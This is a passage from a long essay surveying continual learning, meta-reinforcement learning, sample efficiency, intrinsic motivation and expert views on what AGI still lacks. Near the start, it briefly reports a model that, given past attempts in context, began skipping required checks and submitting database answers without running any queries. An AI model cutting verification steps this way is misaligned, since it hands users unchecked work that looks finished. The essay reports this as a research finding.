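Learning in context helped far more than updating the weights, and combining the two helped slightly more than context alone. But each series had only 21 to 44 tasks, which favors context because weight updates usually need more data. In the longest series, which involved repairing database queries, updating the weights did slightly better than the best use of context.

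Weight updates also changed how the model used its experience. With past attempts in context, it stopped looking up things it already knew, but it also started skipping checks that each new task required. In the database series, it increasingly submitted answers without running any queries. Adding GRPO, which updates the weights, restored most of the checks while unnecessary lookups stayed low.

### The case against

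The most obvious problem is that long contexts require a lot of computation and memory. For each new token, a standard Transformer with 10 million tokens in context would have to search through about 78 times as many stored items as one with 128,000. It would also have to keep them all in memory, separately for each user. Models that search only part of the context do less computation, but they may miss relevant information.

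Long contexts can also make a model perform worse. Dario Amodei, whom Patel quotes in the essay, says this can happen when a company trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones. Patel infers that skills learned over short tasks may not carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into the remark. The Transformers that matched the exact Bayesian method over 256 steps but failed badly over 1,024 are more direct evidence. Training on longer contexts is a known remedy, but it is expensive.

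Even if a model learned perfectly from a long context, it could use what it learned only in that job. Patel estimates that 30–50% of a laboratory's computation goes into running models for users. Almost none of that experience improves the model, although this is when it works with actual organisations and makes its typical mistakes. Notes can pass on some of this experience, but Patel doubts that they can pass on skill. In a monologue for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he imagines a beginner who tries to play the saxophone, fails, and leaves written notes for another beginner. The analogy works best for skills that are hard to put into words. It is weaker against systems that keep the full record of their attempts, since AdA learned new skills from such a record within minutes.

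Summaries can also lose earlier lessons when they are rewritten. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods by teaching Qwen3-8B to use tools, then answer financial questions, then answer biology questions. One method kept the weights fixed and repeatedly rewrote the model's instructions. It improved performance on finance by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Only one method finished at or above its starting level in all three subjects. It updated the weights while pulling the model's predictions towards those of its previous version. A developer could avoid the first method's forgetting by saving separate instructions for each subject, but then something would have to choose the right set, and lessons from different subjects would never combine.

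### The big world hypothesis

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argue that training cannot cover enough of the world to leave an agent with little to learn in use. Their big world hypothesis implies that an agent's knowledge of the world is only an approximation, which it has to keep updating.

The hypothesis applies even to a world that never changes, because a limited memory is more useful if its contents keep changing. Suppose a courier can remember 100 streets in a city of 10,000, and works in a different neighbourhood of 100 streets each month. A courier who stops learning after the first month will only ever know those first 100 streets, but one who keeps replacing old streets with new ones can soon know every street needed that month.

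It's hard to dispute that the world is bigger than any agent, if only because it contains other agents just as complex. But the hypothesis doesn't establish whether learning has to happen in the weights or can happen in the context. The courier could carry a new map each month, just as a model can start each job with a new context. Changing the weights becomes necessary only if a single job requires more information than the context can hold, or if the model needs to use what it learned in one job to do better at the next.

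### Loss of plasticity

An alternative to a long context is to keep training the network for as long as it is in use. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that ordinary training methods eventually stop working under these conditions, as the network gets worse at learning new tasks. This loss of plasticity is different from forgetting, which makes a network worse at tasks it has already learned.

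In one experiment, researchers trained a network on a long series of tasks built from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In each task, the network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, from 1,200 pictures, and was then tested on 200 others. The tasks were equally hard on average, so any decline in accuracy had to come from the network. On early tasks, it classified up to 88% of the test pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as a linear network, one of the simplest kinds of model, or worse.

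Another experiment used a larger network and added new kinds of picture five at a time, up to 100. At first the network benefited from its earlier training and beat one trained from scratch on the same pictures. After 40 kinds it fell behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

The effect was strongest in reinforcement learning. A simulated four-legged robot had to walk forward while the floor's friction changed every 2 million steps. PPO, a standard algorithm, did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. Even when the friction stayed constant, the robot's performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode.

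Many of the networks' units, the simple elements that they consist of, had stopped responding or become near copies of each other. According to Amii, the Alberta research institute that took part in the work, as many as 90% of a network's units can go dead. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, trains the network in the usual way but occasionally replaces a unit that contributes little. It keeps a running score for each unit $i$:

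$$u_i \leftarrow 0.99\,u_i + 0.01\,|h_i| \sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

where $h_i$ is the unit's output and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $k$ in the next layer. A unit scores low if its output is close to zero or if later units barely use it. The algorithm gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the replacement doesn't disturb what the network already does. New units have a period of protection, since they would otherwise have the lowest scores and go straight back out. Replacement is rare. In a layer of 512 units, the algorithm replaced about one every 200 updates.

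With this change, the network kept learning through 5,000 picture tasks and lost no plasticity in the experiment with 100 kinds of picture. With the change and a slight penalty on large weights, the robot also kept walking. Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting learning requires a random element as well as gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting weights. But a penalty on large weights alone also preserved plasticity over the 5,000 picture tasks, which makes their results a little less clear-cut. The penalty helped less on the robot, because it kept the weights too small for the robot to settle on good behaviour.

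### Do large models have the same problem?

These networks were tiny compared with language models, and Dohare and colleagues say a systematic study of large ones would have cost too much. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* makes a good case that continual learning is easier for larger networks. Developers train language models in several very different stages, from predicting text to reinforcement learning, and this would fail if each stage destroyed what the model learned in the last or kept it from learning in the next. New learning interferes less with earlier learning in larger networks, and networks that have already trained on a lot of data forget less than new ones. A network that seems to have forgotten a task often still holds most of the relevant information, and retraining its last layers recovers the skill.

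A handful of training stages is still very different from thousands of tasks. The robot did well for millions of steps before it collapsed, so success over a few stages doesn't show that a large model could keep learning for years. According to the essay, the main weakness is instead that language models learn new fields less efficiently than their enormous training would suggest, whereas a mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster.

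Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they called synthetic data "a big mistake" because they think no simulator can match the world's complexity. In Sutton's view, language models cover about 25% of what intelligence involves, and the thinking that led to continual backpropagation can also cure catastrophic forgetting completely. Their goal is a network with a trillion weights that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

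The published experiments don't yet support that claim about forgetting. In the test with 100 kinds of picture, the network kept training on the old kinds throughout, so that the results would reflect plasticity and not forgetting. Protecting useful units from replacement avoids one cause of forgetting, but ordinary gradient updates can still overwrite what those units have learned.

### Compressing the context into weights

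Tandon and colleagues' method, a form of test-time training, lets a model keep training on the text it is reading. The model predicts each token, compares its prediction with the real one, and adjusts some of its weights. In simplified form, the rule and the quantity that the outer loop minimises are

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell_t(W_{t-1}), \qquad \mathcal{L}(W_0) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(W_{t-1})$$

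$W_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ tokens, $\ell_t$ is the error on token $t$, $\nabla$ gives the direction in which that error rises fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. As in MAML, the outer loop searches for good starting weights, $W_0$. In a small demonstration, a Transformer without attention had no memory other than these weight adjustments. The adjustments hardly helped when they began from ordinary weights, but with meta-learned starting weights the network did almost as well as a Transformer with full attention.

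The full method updates a quarter of the network's layers after every thousand tokens, and its attention reaches back only 8,000 tokens. With 3 billion weights and a context of 128,000 tokens, it predicted text slightly better than full attention and ran 2.7 times as fast. But it was very poor at recalling details, retrieving a passkey hidden in a text of that length only 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention. Although the method makes long contexts faster to process, it doesn't carry lessons from one document to the next, because the model returns to $W_0$ for each new document.

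Behrouz and colleagues propose memory that changes at several speeds. They point out that a Transformer has only the two extremes, since its attention updates with every token and its other layers never update after training. Their design, Hope, adds layers that update at intermediate rates and a module that learns its own update rule. Hope did better than a standard Transformer on language tests. Gabe Goodhart, an IBM engineer quoted in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, thinks the results don't solve forgetting but that spreading updates over several timescales could reduce it.

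Periodic consolidation comes closest to lasting learning. In October 2026 Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, described a procedure with three steps:

1. Give the model some new information and have it write questions that the information might help with later.
2. Have it answer them with the information in its context.
3. Add some new units to the network, freeze all the old weights, and train only the new units until the model gives similar answers without the information.

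The study measured how much of the benefit of having a document remained after consolidation. If a model answers 20% of questions correctly without the document, 80% with it, and 74% after consolidation, it has kept 54 of the 60 points gained, or 90%. After 50 factual updates in a row, a model with 14 billion weights kept 88.9% of the benefit and 99.8% of its performance on unrelated questions. An earlier method for editing facts kept 22.7% and 96.0%.

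This is impressive progress on forgetting, although 50 facts are far fewer than an employee learns in six months, and the network grows a little with each update. The procedure also makes permanent only what the model could already do with the information in its context, so it won't teach the model a trade that it can't learn there. Reinforcement learning on the job could go further, because it rewards behaviour that the model finds by trial and error. In the comparison of eight methods, GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, was the best at replacing outdated facts, though it was sensitive to noisy rewards.

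A more unusual approach lets the model choose how to change its own weights. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) describes a November 2026 experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights studied its own failures in mathematics. It found a pattern of activity linked to answers that ran out of space, and edited its weights to weaken it. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 points. The edit corrected a bad habit and didn't add knowledge, but it shows that a model can sometimes choose a useful update by reasoning.

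Some of the remaining obstacles are practical. Safety tests, security reviews and customers' checks apply to one particular set of weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that losing these assurances is a bigger drawback of updating a released model than the computation required. Stephanie Chan noted in a talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a model that doesn't change. So companies may keep weights fixed even after they know how to update them.

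### New ideas or extensions?

Most of these remedies extend older methods. Test-time training on text revives a technique called dynamic evaluation and adds MAML's outer loop. Consolidation combines distillation with practice questions, and continual backpropagation adds one step to the standard training algorithm. All of them had worked in published experiments by the end of 2026, so they count as known methods under the rule proposed at the start.

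Opinions differ on whether they will be enough. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Amodei has called continual learning "not as difficult as it seems", and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Published results fall well short of such a solution. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) sets a demanding but reasonable standard that the agent should learn throughout one uninterrupted life, with no resets and no signal when the task changes. Mirtaheri and colleagues' agents began every attempt in a fresh copy of the environment, and even the image tests of continual backpropagation reset the network's last layer whenever the task changed.

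Others expect a larger redesign. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own* describes a March 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for a separate control system that would determine when an agent learns by watching and when it learns by acting. Sutton's design, from his talk *The Oak Architecture*, gives every weight its own learning speed and adjusts those speeds by meta-learning. The essay on the real problems of continual learning leaves open whether notes, retrieval and distillation will be enough once they work together efficiently, or whether researchers will have to remove the sharp boundary between context and weights.

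In principle, meta-RL could learn a rule for lasting learning by itself. Tandon and colleagues note that their model can also be seen as a recurrent network whose hidden state is the weights it updates. Seen this way, RL² and a network that changes its own weights differ mostly in size and speed, and an outer loop can train either. To produce lasting learning, the outer loop would need to reward an agent for how well it handles later tasks, including old ones that come back after a long gap.

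The difficulty is that the trials must be long. In the experiment that added five kinds of pictures at a time, ordinary training looked better than starting afresh until the network had been trained on 40 kinds. An outer loop whose trials ended there would have had little signal favoring a rule that preserves plasticity. Longer trials would reveal the difference but take much more compute. Meta-learning only a few settings in small networks, such as how often to replace unused units, would take less. Such a simple rule might carry over to larger networks and longer lifetimes, but researchers would still have to run it for a long time to find out.

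## Can such agents learn from scarce experience and find their own goals?

Even an agent that never stops learning often gets very little experience outside a simulator. Sample efficiency measures how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Meta-RL agents have two kinds of sample efficiency, because their outer loop learns slowly and their inner loop learns fast. AdA practised for centuries of simulated time so that it could learn a new XLand game within minutes.

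Supporters of the scale view argue that the slow outer loop only has to run once. If a skill takes a million attempts to train and a billion user sessions then use it, training took a thousandth of an attempt per session.

### Experience that nobody can replay

Patel objects, in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay on learning on the job, that many skills can't be learned through repeated attempts because no program can reset the situation and replay it. The verdict in a court trial, for example, may take years, and nobody can rerun the trial with a different opening statement to find out whether the original one lost the case.

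One response is to make more of the world replayable. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects this to work for robotics, where developers would build conventional simulators from real data, train robots in them with reinforcement learning, and return the robots to the real world. An election would be much harder to simulate, because the simulator would have to predict how voters and rival candidates react to things nobody has tried.

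The other response is to rely on the inner loop for one-off situations. An agent wouldn't need a thousand elections if practice on other tasks had taught it to learn from one campaign as quickly as a good campaign manager does. Patel calls it an open empirical question whether training will generalise that far. If it does, his objection is much weaker, because slow learning in training would no longer matter where experience is scarce.

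### How much a reward can teach

The outer loop is slow partly because a pass-or-fail reward contains so little information. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$, learning whether it succeeded provides on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is at most 1 bit, when success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of 1%, the two terms are 0.066 and 0.014, so an attempt provides about 0.08 bits, and it takes at least 12 attempts to gain one bit. In another Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel compares this with supervised learning, in which the learner sees the right answer and gains $-\log_2 p$ bits.

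| Chance of success | Bits from pass or fail | Bits from seeing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.001% | 0.0002 | 16.6 |

A pass-or-fail reward provides no more information after a month's work than after a one-word answer, so the information per unit of computation falls as tasks get longer.

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information language models gain from training on text and from reinforcement learning. Late in its training on text, a model gains up to about 3 bits from each token it predicts. An agent on a task that takes a person an hour or two might produce a million tokens before it receives a reward that carries at most 1 bit of information. On these figures, reinforcement learning on long tasks provides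 roughly a millionth as much information for the same computation.

Ord cautions that these figures are ceilings, which a model may not reach. He adds that partial marks can carry more than one bit, and that a bit about whether a plan worked may be worth more than a bit about the wording of a forum post. He guesses that reinforcement learning will keep producing deep skill at the tasks people train on, but with less of the unplanned breadth that came from training on text. The small models that Xi and colleagues trained fit this guess, since they improved far more in the environment they trained in than in others. But models have since gone from tasks of an hour or two to tasks of 27 hours, so the low ceiling hasn't stopped progress on long tasks of the kinds that laboratories train on.

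The ceiling also limits only what an agent learns from the reward. Patel notes that an entrepreneur whose company fails has learned much more than the fact that it failed, and he says it isn't clear what the equivalent would be in machine learning. The inner loop of a meta-RL agent is at least a partial equivalent. When AdA saw two objects turn into a third, it could use that observation in its next attempt even if it had earned no reward.

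### Which action deserves the credit?

Even when a reward is informative, the training algorithm has to determine which actions led to it, a problem called credit assignment. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same score. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on the problem, Zhang (2026) points out that if an agent calls the wrong tool in its third turn and then does everything right, the later turns receive the same penalty as the mistake. In one software-repair setup, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt.

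The oldest remedy is to train a second network, called a value function or critic, to estimate the chance of success from each point in an attempt. An action's credit is the change in that estimate. If the critic estimates a programming agent's chance of success at 60% before it deletes a file and 10% afterwards, the deletion scores −0.5, however the attempt ends.

Many developers dropped critics because GRPO is simpler and uses less memory. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with methods that use a critic in more than 1,200 training runs. Critics generally helped when each update used few attempts. GRPO caught up when updates used many, and longer tasks required more attempts. On a simulated running robot with 5-step episodes, GRPO was ahead from 16 attempts per update, but with 200-step episodes, two of the three versions with a critic were still ahead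 at 65,536. So critics are most useful where experience is scarce, but they also have to learn their estimates from experience. For a one-off situation, a critic would need to have learned from other situations what progress looks like.

Another remedy is to return to a point partway through an attempt and continue from there several times. *FOCUS* (2026) does this where doing so should most improve the critic's estimates. With a model of 9 billion weights, it beat the strongest alternative by 7.2 percentage points on a benchmark of difficult web searches. But the method only works if the trainer can restore the earlier state, so it can't be used for a trial or an election.

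Step-by-step feedback makes replay unnecessary if someone can judge the steps. For example, a grader can reward sound early reasoning in a proof that later goes wrong. Patel notes that developers have struggled to build reliable graders of this kind for language models.

Many environments also explain in words what went wrong. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, train models on these explanations. Their method has the model reread its own attempt with the feedback in its context, and scores each token $y_t$ by how much the feedback changes its probability:

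$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $f$ is the feedback, and $y_{<t}$ is the attempt up to that token. In one example, the model wrote a program to list the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback was that it should not include $n$. The tokens that made the program include $n$ became less probable, while the probabilities of most others hardly changed. On competitive programming problems, the method reached GRPO's final accuracy of 41.2% with a quarter as many attempts and went on to reach 48.8%. Larger models gained more, since they are better at learning from context. The inner loop can therefore make the outer loop more efficient.

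This is the most promising remedy for one-off experience, because a court that rejects an argument usually gives its reasons. But explanations after the fact can be wrong, and Zhang proves that records alone sometimes can't correct them. Suppose a shop makes a profit every week and runs price cuts in half of those weeks, for reasons nobody wrote down. The cuts may have prevented losses in the weeks they ran. Or they may have been harmless in those weeks but would have caused losses in the others. Both explanations fit the records perfectly, but price cuts help on average under the first and hurt under the second.

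### What people bring to a new game

People often learn from little experience because they already know a lot that is relevant. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured this by redrawing a simple platform game so that players couldn't use what they knew. The player had to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. The layout and rules stayed the same, and 120 new people played each version.

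| Version of the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Objects with misleading appearances | 6.1 minutes |
| Platforms and ladders that don't look alike or stand out | 7.6 minutes |
| Objects hidden among coloured decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes |
| All of this visual knowledge unusable | 20 minutes |

Knowing that keys open doors mattered less than expecting the screen to contain distinct objects worth visiting. Without any of these expectations, people moved almost at random, and many gave up.

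Strong priors can also mislead. In another game, people walked straight to a princess, which ended the game, and missed rewards hidden elsewhere. An agent that moved at random earned almost four times as much.

These results fit the Bayesian account of meta-RL, in which fast learning comes from a good prior and an outer loop can supply one. But priors about objects may not explain the whole gap. A reinforcement learning agent needed about 4 million actions to finish a smaller game of the same type. At about 3,000 actions a minute, people would take around 60,000 in 20 minutes of the hardest version. They still knew about gravity, keyboards and games in general, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a better learning method from that of the remaining priors.

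### Learning the rules and planning with them

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) builds human-like priors into an agent called EMPA. The agent represents a game as a short program that states what kinds of object exist, what happens when two kinds touch, and how the player wins or loses. With ten kinds of object, there are more than $10^{37}$ such programs. EMPA uses Bayes' rule to find the programs that best explain what it has seen, then simulates possible moves in the most probable one and picks a plan. When it doesn't know what happens when two kinds touch, it plans how to bring them together.

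The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games and measured learning efficiency as

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{levels completed}}{\text{levels in the game}} \times \frac{\text{levels completed}}{\text{steps taken}}$$

A player who wins all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 0.005. EMPA's score was between a tenth and ten times the human score in 79 of the 90 games. DDQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22. When the researchers replaced EMPA's directed exploration with random moves, the agent failed badly in games that required a long sequence of steps before any reward.

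EMPA is the strongest evidence for combining an explicit world model with planning. A world model can learn from everything the agent sees, so it matters less that rewards carry little information. It also lets an agent rehearse. An agent can't rerun a negotiation, but with a good model of the other side it could simulate a hundred openings before choosing one.

However, EMPA had a lot of help. It received a list of objects and their positions instead of an image, and it described games in a subset of the language they were written in. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work in environments that fit the agent's possible theories less closely. They also suggest that meta-learning might supply the same priors. DDQN started each game with no knowledge, so its poor results don't show that meta-RL would need EMPA's design.

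Language models have since come close to EMPA's results without its built-in theory. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on 12 games of the same type, giving them a text description that identified objects by colour instead of name. The models' weights stayed fixed, so all learning took place in context. The models typically needed about as many steps as people did to win a level for the first time. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 65% of levels, compared with 64% for EMPA, 28% for DDQN and 75% for people.

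The comparison has some weaknesses. The prompt described how such games generally work and gave hints about discovering rules, and the models may have read about similar games in training. People had 60 seconds per level, while the models had a fixed number of steps. After their first win, people improved more than the models did, reaching a median of 32 steps, against 45 to 88 for the models. Smaller models in particular tended to repeat their first winning route even after noticing a shorter one.

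Still, the result is hard to square with an argument by Julian Togelius and colleagues, reported in NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, that language models do surprisingly badly at unfamiliar games unless someone builds game-specific software around them. Botos and colleagues used no such software. But their games are small grids, whereas Togelius and colleagues have in mind full video games that take a skilled person tens of hours to learn.

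These models had no separate world model, but Richens and colleagues' theorem suggests that a general agent has to contain one in some form. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) tested whether writing the model out explicitly helps, using the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which players have to discover the rules. Some agents had to write a program that simulated the game, while others only kept notes in words. Agents that also simplified their program and checked it against every past observation came first in all four main comparisons, sometimes narrowly. Without those two steps, writing a program wasn't reliably better than keeping notes, and notes did better in both tests with GPT-5.5. With the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, the agent with notes finished every level in 41% fewer actions than the human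 baseline.

Requiring an explicit, tested world model helps agents, especially weaker ones, but strong enough agents can do without the requirement. The games were public before GPT-5.6 Sol came out, so its scores may overstate how well it would do on new games.

An agent that already has the rules needs even less practice. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents the source code of several standard environments and asked for programs that could play them. The programs matched or beat agents trained by reinforcement learning, with far less interaction. This suggests that much of the experience in ordinary training goes into discovering how the environment works. An agent in a courtroom would have no source code to read, so it would still have to build its model from general knowledge and a few observations.

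### Choosing what to practise

In all these experiments someone else set the goal. Meta-RL also trains agents on rewards that people or their programs supply. But people often decide for themselves what to learn. A child may spend an afternoon trying to skim stones, with no reward except getting better at it.

Human-level generality, defined as the ability to learn any task a person can, doesn't strictly require an agent to invent its own goals. But even a person who is given a goal, such as becoming a carpenter, has to choose what to practise each day, usually without anyone scoring that choice.

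Researchers have tried to motivate agents to do this with intrinsic rewards, which the agents generate themselves. An agent with a curiosity reward, for example, is rewarded for reaching situations it failed to predict. The agent that solved the small platform game in 4 million actions had a curiosity reward, while a standard algorithm was still far from a solution after 10 million steps. The full game that people played was still too hard for such agents. Simple curiosity can also keep an agent watching something random, such as a screen of static, because it never becomes predictable.

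Rewarding learning progress avoids that trap by paying for improvement rather than surprise. For a goal $g$, it can be as simple as

$$LP_g = (\text{recent success rate on } g) - (\text{earlier success rate on } g)$$

An agent that chooses goals by learning progress would practise stacking three blocks if its success rate there had risen from 20% to 50%, while staying at 100% with one block and 0% with ten. *MAGELLAN* (2025) applies this idea to language-model agents with a very large number of possible goals, by having them predict their own learning progress.

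An outer loop can also learn what should count as interesting. RL² already encourages some exploration, although AdA explored less cleverly than an ideal agent would. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) uses a more direct method. The agent learns from an intrinsic reward throughout its lifetime, and the outer loop adjusts that reward to increase the total task reward the agent earns over a lifetime.

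In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) used an outer loop to search for short programs that compute a curiosity reward. They chose programs because network weights had transferred only between very similar tasks. The search found two new algorithms that matched or beat published human designs on tasks as different as navigating a grid, landing a spacecraft and making a simulated ant walk. Meta-learned curiosity can therefore transfer quite widely, at least when it is expressed as a short program. However, people still supplied the final reward used to judge the programs in each task.

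Language models might have absorbed from human text a sense of what is worth learning, and systems such as OMNI-EPIC rely on this when they ask a model to propose interesting tasks. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a potion-making game. In each of 144 rounds, the player chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe. Some recipes contained clues to others. A surprise test on all the potions followed, with no extra pay, so people had little reason besides interest to learn more than one recipe.

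People gradually explored and learned to make different potions, each in their own way. Most models either kept making one potion they had already learned to make or performed surprisingly badly. Asking the models to reason first, or to act like the human participants, helped only a little. The five models date from 2025 or earlier, but a later test with GPT-5.4 led to the same conclusion.

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) reports much richer behaviour. The researchers left 13 copies of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours each, with some blocks, a rock and a ring, and gave them no task. The world and each agent's context reset every hour, but the agent's notes remained. The agents built towers, spelled their names, invented forms of bowling and basketball, and ran experiments. One discovered that it could throw a block much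 higher while jumping.

Afterwards, the agents generally beat inexperienced ones on four tests, such as building the tallest tower in a fixed time. Deleting a note about a technique made an agent worse at the test that needed it, and deleting a false belief made an agent better. The play had therefore taught the agents something useful, though they stored it in their notes, not their weights. In the main runs, the agents also had a file describing them as curious and easily bored, so people had supplied part of their motive.

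The two studies' results may differ because of the models, the instructions or the environments. The potion game shows whether each choice succeeded, which encourages a model trained on rewards to repeat what worked, while the island environment gives no scores.

Both studies also suggest a way to train this ability with known methods. An outer loop could give an agent free time in a new world, then test it in ways it can't predict, and reward only the test results. Agents that practised useful things would do best. Credit assignment is again the difficulty, because a single pass-or-fail test after 30 hours of play would provide at most one bit of information about thousands of choices. Learning progress could serve as an earlier signal, but the outer loop would still need many long trials to identify which kinds of progress lead to better test results.

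## How many ideas are missing, and could AI find them?

Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until 2026 and is now its chair, thinks that at most one or two big ideas are missing, and perhaps none. In January 2026, he leaned towards thinking at least one was needed (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*). By April, in Y Combinator's interview *Demis Hassabis*, he put the odds of that at about even. He listed continual learning, long-term reasoning, parts of memory and consistency as unsolved, but thought incremental improvements to existing techniques might solve them.

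His forecasts shortened over the same year. In January he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with all human cognitive abilities, in five to ten years. By October he expected it in two to three, as Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* reports. So he evidently expects any missing idea to be found soon.

### What the others think is missing

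Yann LeCun has proposed a different kind of network, called JEPA. It compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary, whereas a language model predicts the next token. Given a video of a car on a tree-lined road, it could predict where the car will be without predicting how each leaf moves. A second system would use its predictions to compare plans before acting, then learn from the consequences. According to Transformer, a robot running V-JEPA 2, a version built at Meta, followed commands to move objects it had never seen before. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, hopes to extend this kind of planning well beyond short, specific tasks.

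Given Richens and colleagues' theorem about world models, the strongest version of LeCun's case is that language models learn a poor world model, or learn one too slowly.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said that AI was returning to an age of research, with much bigger computers. He thinks the main gap is that models generalise far worse than people. David Silver objects to starting from human data. François Chollet co-founded a company in 2025 to combine neural networks with a search over programs.

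People at the leading laboratories have more faith in known methods. Dario Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalise as it broadens, and thinks continual learning will be easier than it looks. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said AGI had arrived, according to Latent Space. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, more modestly called the model the automated research intern he had wanted.

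Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at Baseten, described an intermediate position to Patel. He wonders how far a Transformer trained with reinforcement learning falls short of the best learner that could run on a chip. Known methods might reach human level and still be far from that optimum.

For each position, the last column of this table gives an observation that would count strongly against it. These tests follow from the positions, though the researchers didn't propose them.

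| | Missing ingredient | Evidence against the position |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Possibly lasting learning, memory and long-term planning | To his leaning in January: today's methods, scaled up, produce an agent that keeps learning for years |
| LeCun | Prediction of abstract summaries, and planning with them | A language model without either learns to drive in 50 hours |
| Sutskever | Generalisation as good as people's | More training environments alone close the gap on unfamiliar kinds of task |
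| Silver | Learning from experience without human data | Agents that start from nothing stay far behind those that start from text, with equal computation |
| Chollet | Efficient learning of new skills, helped by program search | A plain network learns unfamiliar tasks from as little experience as people need |
| Amodei | Probably nothing | Models trained in thousands of environments still need a new one for each new kind of work |

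The Transformer article's writer had to log 50 hours of supervised practice for a driving licence in Florida. Waymo's system has driven more than 200 million miles.

Everyone in the table has a commercial interest in being right. LeCun, Sutskever, Silver and Chollet have founded companies that would be less attractive to investors if known methods were enough, and so has Richard Sutton, who wants agents that never stop learning. Anthropic and OpenAI raise enormous sums for computation, which would be harder to justify if known methods weren't enough. Alphabet, where Hassabis is chief scientist, sells large models and pays for long-range research, so his middle position suits it too. These interests are a reason to discount everyone's confidence, but not a reason to favour one side.

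### Was training models to reason a new idea?

The best recent test case is the reasoning model, which became standard in 2025. Earlier language models usually answered immediately. A reasoning model first writes out its working, sometimes for thousands of tokens, and is trained with RLVR to reach correct final answers. Writing out the working lets the model use more computation on a hard question and store intermediate results. Training makes useful habits more common, such as checking a step or abandoning a failed approach.

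In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (October 2025), Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of problems that take experts hours or days, had risen from about 10% to about 25% since the start of that year. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers over 100 fields, the best score had risen from about 5% to about 25%. They say these gains came largely without larger training runs, which suggests to them that other clever techniques remain undiscovered.

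The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm* argues the opposite, that scale was the main reason for each advance from GPT-2 to GPT-6. This view also has some merit, because developers later gave reasoning training far more computation. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

The ideas behind reasoning models were certainly old. Hassabis regards today's reasoning models as a return to ideas that DeepMind pioneered with AlphaGo. In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues trained a language model on its own written reasoning, keeping the examples that reached the right answer. If a method counts as known once it has worked in a published experiment of any size, training models to reason was known by the end of 2023. A supporter of scale would have been right that year if they meant larger versions of anything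 in the literature, but wrong if they meant larger networks trained on more text.

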